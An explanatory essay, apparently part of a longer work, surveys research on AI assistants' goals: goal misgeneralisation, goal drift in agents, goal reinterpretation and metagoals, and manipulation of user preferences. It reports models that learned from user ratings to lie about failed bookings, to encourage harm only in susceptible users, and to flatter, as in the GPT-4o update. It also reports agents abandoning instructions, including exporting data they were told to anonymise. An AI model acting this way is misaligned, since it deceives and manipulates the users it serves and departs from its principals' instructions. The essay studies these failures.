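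In simulated mazes with 64 states, the method needed an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In a four-room layout, both needed 3.2. Preparing the questions took about five minutes even in these tiny worlds, so a real city would require approximations.

The researchers also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single question. In one scenario, the user wanted coffee and expected dark roast from the shelf, because they believed the robot couldn't open the fridge or pantry where the light roast was. 69% of participants said they would buy the robot that asked once. This preference was significant across both scenarios together but not for the coffee scenario alone, where the robot that asked about everything had five questions, compared with 22 in the other scenario.

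The method assumes that users always answer correctly, but in the study participants' answers matched the best plan only 68% of the time, and nearly everyone got the question about loading the coffee beans wrong. The method also finds only bottlenecks, which are subgoals the user believes are unavoidable, so it won't discover that a user has stopped taking sugar if they forgot to mention it.

### A goal that only went along with the right one

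Even if the designers choose the right top-level goal, training may instil a different one. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) follows a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues in defining goal misgeneralisation as an agent keeping its abilities but pursuing a goal other than the one its training rewarded. For example, an assistant whose goal has misgeneralised might make excellent coffee for someone who wanted tea.

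This can happen when two goals lead to almost the same behaviour in training. Suppose an assistant trains in homes where people want coffee on 99% of mornings. The right drink is worth 4 and the wrong one −6. An assistant that always makes what the person wants earns 4, and one that always makes coffee earns 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 6 = 3.9, so training only weakly favours the first. In a home where people want tea half the time, the first still earns 4 but the second earns −1.

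More varied training would separate the two goals if the designers knew which differences to include. A fixed top-level goal gives no protection here, because training fixed the wrong goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a milder problem, in which an agent is drawn to an object that is often a means to a goal, even when the object is useless. When a key opened a door blocking the way, the agent collected it and reached the goal every time. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Given two paths, one with a useless key, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time.

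This shows that success on tasks where a subgoal matters is poor evidence that an agent will ignore the subgoal when it's irrelevant. It doesn't show that the agent had a lasting goal of collecting keys. The agent may have expected the key to be useful later, as keys in games usually are, and the detour did little harm.

### Drift over long tasks

Language-model agents often receive their goal as a written instruction at the start of a long task. Goal drift means gradually departing from that goal during the task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents could adopt a subgoal and then stop pursuing it.

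Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Its instructions were to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions and sell its high-emission shares. The agent had to check the fund's size and notice for itself when to switch. The profit phase lasted up to 64 rounds of trading, and the researchers then watched the agent for 10 more. They ran each test 20 times.

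They measured drift in two ways, both by comparing the tested agent with one that had pursued the original goal throughout. Drift through action is how much smaller a fraction of its available money the tested agent puts into the right stocks. If the comparison agent invests 80% of its money in them and the tested agent 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is how much more the tested agent still holds in old, wrong stocks at the end.

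The experiment tested four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and hardly drifted through inaction, even after a temporary phase of more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. In general, longer temporary phases led to more drift, and drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. For example, almost all the new shares Claude 3.5 Haiku bought were the right ones, but it kept more and more of the old ones. An assistant with this fault would stop placing new coffee orders when the user switched to tea but would not cancel the existing coffee subscription.

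To find the cause, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text. Most drift scores were much lower than before, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own past replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents tend to continue patterns in their own history. The researchers called this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

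Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the tests with newer models and also put pressure on the agents, for instance with messages from people who objected to the fund's strategy. The newer models all kept to their goal almost perfectly through 30 rounds of this pressure, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. But when the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running, several continued in the direction it had drifted.

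In the hardest test, GPT-4o mini spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal and failed to return properly to the main one. A newer model then had 10 rounds to correct this, and only GPT-5.1 consistently did. Most of the others identified the correct goal and put new money into the right shares, but kept the old ones. A fund that starts with 100 in the wrong shares and puts 5 of new money into the right ones each round still has two thirds of its money in the wrong shares after 10 rounds.

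Unclear instructions explain part of this. With explicit instructions to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, GPT-5-mini went from struggling to succeeding consistently, but the other models changed little. In a simulated emergency department, where the agent only had to put a queue of patients in order, most models recovered completely. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. But assistants inherit histories from earlier models whenever their developers upgrade them, and the tests show that an agent that knows the current goal can still fail if nobody clears up what was left from pursuing the previous one.

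Agents can also drift towards values they learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row with a standing instruction, such as to favour speed by skipping a repeated security check. The code contained comments opposing the instruction. GPT-5 mini followed the speed instruction at first but broke it every time by the ninth task. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from protecting privacy, exporting personal data it had been told to anonymise.

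The researchers counted every departure from the instruction as a violation, but some departures might be right for an assistant whose top-level goal is to satisfy the user. A comment in which a colleague reports a security problem is evidence about what the user would want now. The assistant should usually ask the user about such a comment, because anyone who can edit the code can write one, and an agent that obeys whichever comments match its own values is easy to manipulate.

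One possible defence is to have a second agent keep track of the overall goal while the first does the work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes training such an agent to supervise the first and steer it back when it drifts. The working model stays unchanged, so it doesn't have to be retrained on very long tasks. The supervisor still needs to understand the overall goal correctly.

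### Can the top-level goal stay fixed?

The meaning of "satisfy the user" can shift over the years even if the wording stays the same. An assistant has to learn who counts as the user and what counts as being satisfied. In a shared kitchen, the user might be the person who set up the assistant, whoever is in the room, or the whole household.

Suppose someone wants coffee every morning but sleeps badly when they drink it. If "satisfied" means pleased with the morning, a week's coffee is worth 3. If it means glad at the end of the month, the same coffee is worth −2. An assistant that gives the first meaning a probability of 0.9 values the coffee at 2.5. If it later lowers this probability to 0.1, the value falls to −1.5 and the assistant stops buying coffee.

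The numbers and the behaviour are the same as when the user gave up coffee, but here the user still wants coffee, and the assistant has changed how it interprets its own goal. Nobody could tell from the shopping alone which case had occurred, so an assistant should also record its reasons.

*The alignment stability problem*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that any agent that keeps learning after its release is likely to change how it understands its goals, even if it never tries to change them. A sufficiently intelligent planner would try to protect its goals, because it could achieve less of what it wants now if they changed. According to the essay, this protection should work best for a single, coherent goal. An agent that has to balance many goals might end up with only one of them after enough reflection.

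Some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to reinterpret their goals deliberately. They argue that a good agent checks whether a subgoal still serves its purpose, as the two-layer design requires. But nothing obvious stops it from examining the goal above it in the same way, and eventually why it satisfies users at all. Goals stored in a neural network are never perfectly precise, so working out what they require helps the agent achieve them.

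To answer such questions, an agent may consider situations far outside its training, such as what satisfying people would mean if it ran the whole economy. It may reach a conclusion its designers never intended, and if it has long-term memory, it needs to do so only once.

There are good objections to this. An agent that wants to satisfy the user has no reason to decide to want something else. It can also think about a goal without changing it, just as people can wonder why they get thirsty and still be thirsty. Developers train agents heavily to follow instructions, and the resulting goal may be just as hard to reason away.

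The usual reply to the first objection is that the agent would think it had finally understood its goal, not that it was changing it. The reply to the second is that hunger strikers feel hungry and still act on a goal they reached by reasoning. Training agents not to reinterpret their goals is also hard, because developers want them to think carefully about what users really mean, and agents can apply the same skill to the top-level goal.

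The argument makes reinterpretation plausible, but doesn't show how often it would happen or whether the new meaning would be worse. The drift experiments can't show this either, because their agents had an explicit goal and two clear options, which left little to interpret.

Other researchers question whether a capable agent would have a fixed goal. An agent with a fixed goal would defend it, but this doesn't explain why training would produce such an agent. People are highly capable, yet their goals change over a lifetime and they often welcome the change. The best reply is that shifting goals waste effort. If someone's evening self sets an early alarm and their morning self always turns it off, both would do better to agree on a time. An agent with competing goals may therefore settle on a stable compromise.

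Designers of an assistant therefore can't count on a fixed top-level goal appearing or lasting without their help. Stability also isn't always good. If an agent settles on a bad compromise, a person who could have persuaded it to change earlier may no longer be able to.

One commenter on the essay thought the problem was more or less solved by value learning, in which an agent treats its idea of what people want as a guess to be improved. An assistance game works this way, and it easily handles a user who switches from coffee to tea. But the assistant still needs a rule for deciding which observations count as evidence of what the user wants. A fixed rule may be wrong, and if the assistant learns the rule instead, the question of stability arises again for the rule itself.

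### Goals about changing goals

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) is about systems that can rewrite their own software, including their goals. Goertzel doubts that making part of such a system unchangeable would work, because the adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed one, and the system might persuade or bribe someone to change it. Human goals are also too ambiguous to copy exactly into a machine. He instead proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the system's other goals may change.

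A system with a goal-stability metagoal aims for a state in which further changes to the system leave its goals the same. Goertzel bases this on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule that turns the current goals into the next version. If F shrinks the distance between any two sets of goals to at most a fraction c of what it was, with c below 1, then applying F repeatedly leads to a single fixed point, a set of goals that F leaves unchanged.

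Goertzel applies the theorem to probability distributions over a system's possible states, but a single number is enough to show how it works. Let *x* be the weight an assistant gives to what the user wants in the long run rather than right now, and let each revision replace *x* with 0.8*x* + 0.1. An assistant that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.82, then 0.756, and converges to 0.5.

An assistant that starts at 0.1 also settles at 0.5. The theorem guarantees that the goal will settle, but the revision rule alone determines where. The assistant stays near its original goal only if that goal was already close to the fixed point. Designers could check this in advance, because the total movement can't exceed the first change divided by 1 − c. Here the first change is 0.08 and c is 0.8, so the limit is 0.4, which is how far the first assistant moves. To keep the total below 0.05 with the same c, the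 first change would have to be below 0.01.

Goertzel's other type of metagoal lets goals keep changing at a moderate pace. This gives people time to notice a change and object, but it doesn't limit the total change. A weight that may move by 0.01 a week can move by 0.52 in a year. He also suggests a hybrid that allows gradual change when conditions seem suitable, returns to stability when too much is uncertain, and occasionally permits faster change. The hybrid is the most practical version, but the system would have to judge which conditions apply, and a mistaken reading of its goals could distort that judgement too.

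Goertzel describes his proofs as rough sketches and doesn't expect a complete solution. He gives reasons why a system might satisfy the theorem's condition on average, but doesn't show that any real system does. His objections to fixed parts also concern systems with at least human ability. For today's household assistant, a spending limit that the bank enforces is a good fixed part.

In the two-layer design, a metagoal should slow changes only to the meaning of the top-level goal. If it also slowed changes to subgoals, the assistant would keep buying coffee for weeks after the user had stopped drinking it.

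### The cost of working everything out again

An assistant could avoid stale subgoals most reliably by deriving all of them from the top-level goal before every action, but this quickly becomes impractical. With ten options at each of four levels, it would have 10,000 plans to compare, and some comparisons would require asking the user again.

Checking less often is a reasonable compromise. Suppose a full check of the coffee order costs 0.5 in computing and questions, there is a 2% chance each week that the user gives up coffee, and each unwanted delivery costs 2. With a check every *n* weeks, the average weekly cost is roughly

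0.5/*n* + 0.02(*n* − 1)

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the cost of unwanted coffee. Checking every week costs 0.5 a week, which is more than the mistakes it prevents. Checking every five weeks has the lowest possible cost, 0.18, and checking every ten weeks costs 0.23. Checking every time would be worthwhile for a subgoal that could do serious harm once out of date, such as reordering someone's medicine.

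An assistant can serve the user better by storing each subgoal with the reason for it and a sign that the reason may no longer hold. For example, it could store "Buy coffee while the user drinks it, and check if the tin stays full", which takes almost no space. Such signs reveal only changes that someone anticipated, so occasional full checks are still useful.

Frequent recalculation also makes an assistant less predictable. When the probability that the user wants coffee is close to 0.4, the user's behaviour on a single morning can reverse the decision, and a user relying on the Friday delivery may find the cupboard empty. Requiring somewhat stronger evidence to cancel an order than to continue it would prevent most of this, though a few unwanted bags would arrive.

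Each full check also gives the assistant another chance to reinterpret the top-level goal, but most checks don't need to go that far. To decide whether to buy coffee, the assistant only has to check whether the user still drinks it. If it starts to think "satisfied" should mean something new, it can ask the user before changing what it buys.

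## When the assistant can change the satisfaction it is judged by

An assistant can raise a proxy for satisfaction, such as a user's rating, by making better coffee. It can also make the same coffee seem better, for example by describing stale beans as a rare dark roast. Or it can change the user so that they like coffee they used to dislike.

A user may give a higher rating because they don't know the beans are stale or because their taste has changed, and the rating doesn't show which. A user who finds out about the beans can lower the rating, but one whose taste has changed really is satisfied and has nothing to find out. In goal drift the assistant's goal changes, but here it can stay the same while the user's taste shifts towards whatever the assistant can easily provide.

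### Whose preferences count?

Suppose a user likes freshly ground coffee, and the assistant can satisfy this taste to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant could lead the user to prefer sweet instant coffee by praising it and letting the beans run out. It can make instant coffee almost perfectly, so the user's satisfaction would rise to 0.9, but the instant coffee is worth only 0.1 by the user's original taste.

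The change is a gain from 0.6 to 0.9 if judged by the later preferences, but a loss from 0.6 to 0.1 if judged by the earlier ones. A designer could average the two, giving the later preferences a weight of *w*. The change then looks worthwhile when 0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) > 0.6, or *w* > 0.625. But the designer can't work out from the user's ratings what *w* should be.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for such cases. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request.

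In an assistance game, the parameter θ that describes the person's goals stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change at every step, partly in response to what the assistant does. A rule then has to specify which θ judges each step. Over *H* steps, three of the rules maximise the expected value of

real-time: Σ R(step *t*; θ_t)

final: Σ R(step *t*; θ_H)

initial: Σ R(step *t*; θ₀)

The table applies all eight rules to three days of coffee. The user still prefers fresh coffee on the first day but prefers instant from the second day on. Without the assistant, they would have kept their original taste and made their own fresh coffee, worth 0.5 a day to them.

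| Rule | Preferences that judge each day | Switch to instant? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's on that day | Yes (1.9 against 1.8) | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | Yes (2.7 against 1.8) | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The user's at the start | No (0.3 against 1.8) | Resists later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had that day without the assistant | No (0.3 against 1.8) | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
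| Constrained real-time | The user's on that day, with no influence on them permitted | No | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | The user's now, looking one step ahead | No (0.1 against 0.6) | Misses delayed harm and limits what the assistant can do |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set the user could come to have | No (0.3 against 1.5 without the assistant) | Often permits only doing nothing |

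Judging an assistant by the user's initial preferences can make the user miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, whatever he says later.

Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't solve the problem either. Under the real-time rule, the assistant gains from switching the user to instant coffee only if it plans at least three days ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed. If the change raises average satisfaction above the best level possible without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always have a reason to make it. But a system that looks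 only one step ahead will choose a misleading headline, because it counts today's click but not the trust lost later.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule they considered either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They assumed that the designer knows exactly how the user's preferences would change, so the difficulty would remain even with perfect information about the user.

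### Training on a thumbs-up

Companies can collect ratings for free from the users an assistant is supposed to satisfy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns from such ratings. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was small and already had safety training. Other language models played the users in conversations that started from about 128,000 different situations, and rated its replies. After each round, training made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

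In some situations, the user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage violence and drug use in users who wanted approval for them. It also learned to agree with extreme political views, and to leave out the dangers when a user was unsure whether to try something harmful. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and larger models from another family learned them too.

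At first, all the simulated users rewarded these replies. The researchers then reran the therapy conversations with a majority of users who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character, and it encouraged only them while giving everyone else appropriate answers.

A calculation shows why training favours giving harmful encouragement to susceptible users. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. If 2% of users are susceptible and everyone gets good advice, the average thumbs-up rate is 78.8%. If the susceptible users get harmful encouragement instead, the rate rises to 80.2%. Training can find this small improvement, but a developer watching the average would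 see almost nothing unusual.

Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users when an honest answer would serve them better). When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained and original models scored the same. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data.

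The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant went from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward, so the results don't show how often real people reward harmful replies. They do show that a small minority of users who reward such replies can be enough for a model to learn to produce them. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. Users have less of this protection from an assistant that has studied them for months and knows a great deal about them.

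### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

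The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Even a small weight on approval can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 on quality and 0.1 on approval, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.72. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.71.

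OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

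This case shows that approval can mislead a developer twice, first as a training signal and then as a test of whether the training worked. It can't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, and it doesn't show that the model changed what users wanted.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media feeds have optimised proxies for satisfaction for much longer than chatbots have. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied Twitter, which ranked posts by how likely a user was to reply, share or linger. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users. One set contained the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the other contained the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The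 users rated the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

Users rated the algorithm's posts only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political posts. The algorithm's political posts also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37). Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Judged by time spent, the algorithm seemed to serve users well, but their ratings suggested little benefit overall and a loss for political posts.

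Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's posts by the user's own answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may bring out their reflective preferences, but those can be partisan too. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

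Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that an algorithm that maximises clicks over the long term will also learn to make people more predictable. Someone who clicks on only one topic is easier to serve than someone who clicks equally often on five. Milli and colleagues' study can't test this, because it measured reactions to each feed at a single time. They cite Guess and colleagues, who changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups. That counts against a large, rapid effect of this kind, but not against slower or narrower ones.

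### Flattery and influence in newer assistants

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case of a common tendency. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 widely used models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

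Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people trusted the sycophantic models more and were keener to use them again. Neither a friendlier tone nor believing that the advice came from a human significantly changed people's views of the conflict. The experiments measured people's intentions straight after one exchange, so they don't show what happened to the relationships.

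More recent work suggests that users' ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to be objective ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

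Two hundred people then discussed political questions with one of the four versions. Those who used the objective version rated their satisfaction at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary version, and trusted it less. But ratings for the most sycophantic version didn't differ significantly from those for the ordinary one, so more flattery doesn't always bring more approval. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the finished emails was about the same for all four.

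This doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks. Their instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so a warmer model that was just as honest might have earned better ratings.

There is less evidence that assistants change what people find satisfying. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that affirmed people's views with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. Over time, the affirming AI made conversation with other people seem harder and less rewarding. Users could come to prefer such an assistant even if it didn't improve, because talking to other people would seem worse.

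Models can change people's opinions when instructed to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions. But in the experiments in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model told to argue for one side shifted people's views, while the same model had no detectable effect when it only provided information.

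That result is reassuring about assistants that only answer questions, but less so about training on satisfaction. Such training can teach a model to steer people even if no one instructs it to, as happened in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

### When steering the lesson can't pay

An assistant that learns its goal while acting can also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

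The child will ask the mother even if asking lowers the reward by 1 whatever the career, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. A child who expects both parents to say "doctor" has a reason to ask neither. In a simulation of this case, the agent remained undecided between the two careers and went for the banker's money without asking either parent. It calculated that this was worth 4.9. Under the goal it would have learned by asking, this was worth −0.1, when it could have had 0.9.

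Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that would limit such steering. Let P(*R* | *h*) be the probability that the learning process gives to the reward function *R* after a complete history *h*. The process is "unriggable" if the average reward function it arrives at,

Σ P(*h* | π) Σ P(*R* | *h*) *R*

is the same for every policy π the agent could follow, starting from any point in the history. The agent then can't push the result in one direction on average.

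A leading question illustrates the condition. Suppose the assistant thinks a user is equally likely to prefer fresh or instant coffee, and asks "You'd like instant, wouldn't you?" Everyone who prefers instant says yes, but so do 80% of those who prefer fresh, out of politeness. An assistant that takes the answer literally will conclude "instant" 90% of the time. If it accounts for the politeness using Bayes' rule, a yes raises the probability of instant only to 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a no lowers it to 0. The average is 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.5, the same as before the question, so asking a leading question does not raise the probability of instant on average.

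But even an unriggable process can be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, with the goal of winning. Before the toss, it can choose to have the goals swapped, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. A white win and a black win are each still the goal with a probability of one half, so the average stays the same. The program will choose the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

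The stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", rules this out. It requires that facts about the world determine the goal, and that the agent's actions can only reveal those facts:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*)

The sum runs over all possible worlds μ. In the career example, this holds if the parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they will say. It also holds in an assistance game, because chance fixes θ before the assistant acts. That protection no longer applies if the real user's preferences change in response to the assistant.

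Armstrong and colleagues show that basing any learning process on what would have happened under some fixed policy makes it uninfluenceable. An agent whose goal is whatever is written in an envelope in an hour's time can write the message itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead whatever would have been written had nobody turned it on. Likewise, the coffee assistant could serve the taste its user would have had without it.

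It is hard to work out what that taste would have been. The designers also have to define terms such as "asking" precisely in advance, and a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The condition also leaves the assistant some reasons to change the user, so Derek's assistant could learn his original ambition fairly and still push him into a life he hates.

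### Remedies and good advice

Collecting ratings later would catch many tricks that only make results look better. A traveller who rates a booking at the airport won't reward an assistant for inventing it. But a delayed rating doesn't help if the user's preferences have changed in the meantime. After a month of instant coffee, the user in the example will still report 0.9, and the earlier score of 0.1 will appear only if someone recorded what the user wanted at the start.

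Asking people to reflect before they rate helps separate what they value from what holds their attention, as Milli and colleagues' survey did. But even after reflecting, people can favour an assistant that agrees with them, so developers also need measures that don't depend on approval, such as whether an answer was correct or a booking was made. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' reactions were good.

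Judging an assistant by the user's earlier preferences works well for a short task. Someone who asks for a flight to New York should get one, or hear that the booking failed. Over several years, the same rule would hold people to wishes they had outgrown. A developer could regularly update the record of a user's preferences, but each update would also include any changes the assistant had caused since the last one.

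Limiting an assistant's influence on a user requires an estimate of how the user would have changed without it. Developers could compare similar people with and without the assistant, but this would measure its average effect and reveal little about its effect on any one person. The strictest limits would also forbid most teaching and therapy, where changing people is often the purpose.

A serious objection is that all good advice changes preferences. A friend who takes you to your first opera may leave you wanting something you would once have rated 0.1. The numbers could be exactly the same as in the instant coffee example. Carroll and colleagues similarly show that the same mathematics can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on the story that goes with it.

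The objection is right that an assistant shouldn't avoid all influence, but that doesn't mean developers should reward an assistant for the satisfaction its influence creates. The friend differs from the coffee assistant in how the change came about. You knew you were going to an opera and could have said no, and you would probably still be glad if you learned why your friend had invited you. The coffee drinker might feel differently after learning why the beans ran out.

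A rating records none of this, and Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly represent what people think about how their preferences change. A developer would therefore have to check the assistant's methods separately from its ratings. The assistant could still recommend instant coffee, as long as it was honest about its reasons, kept ordering beans and was not rewarded in training for the user becoming easier to please.
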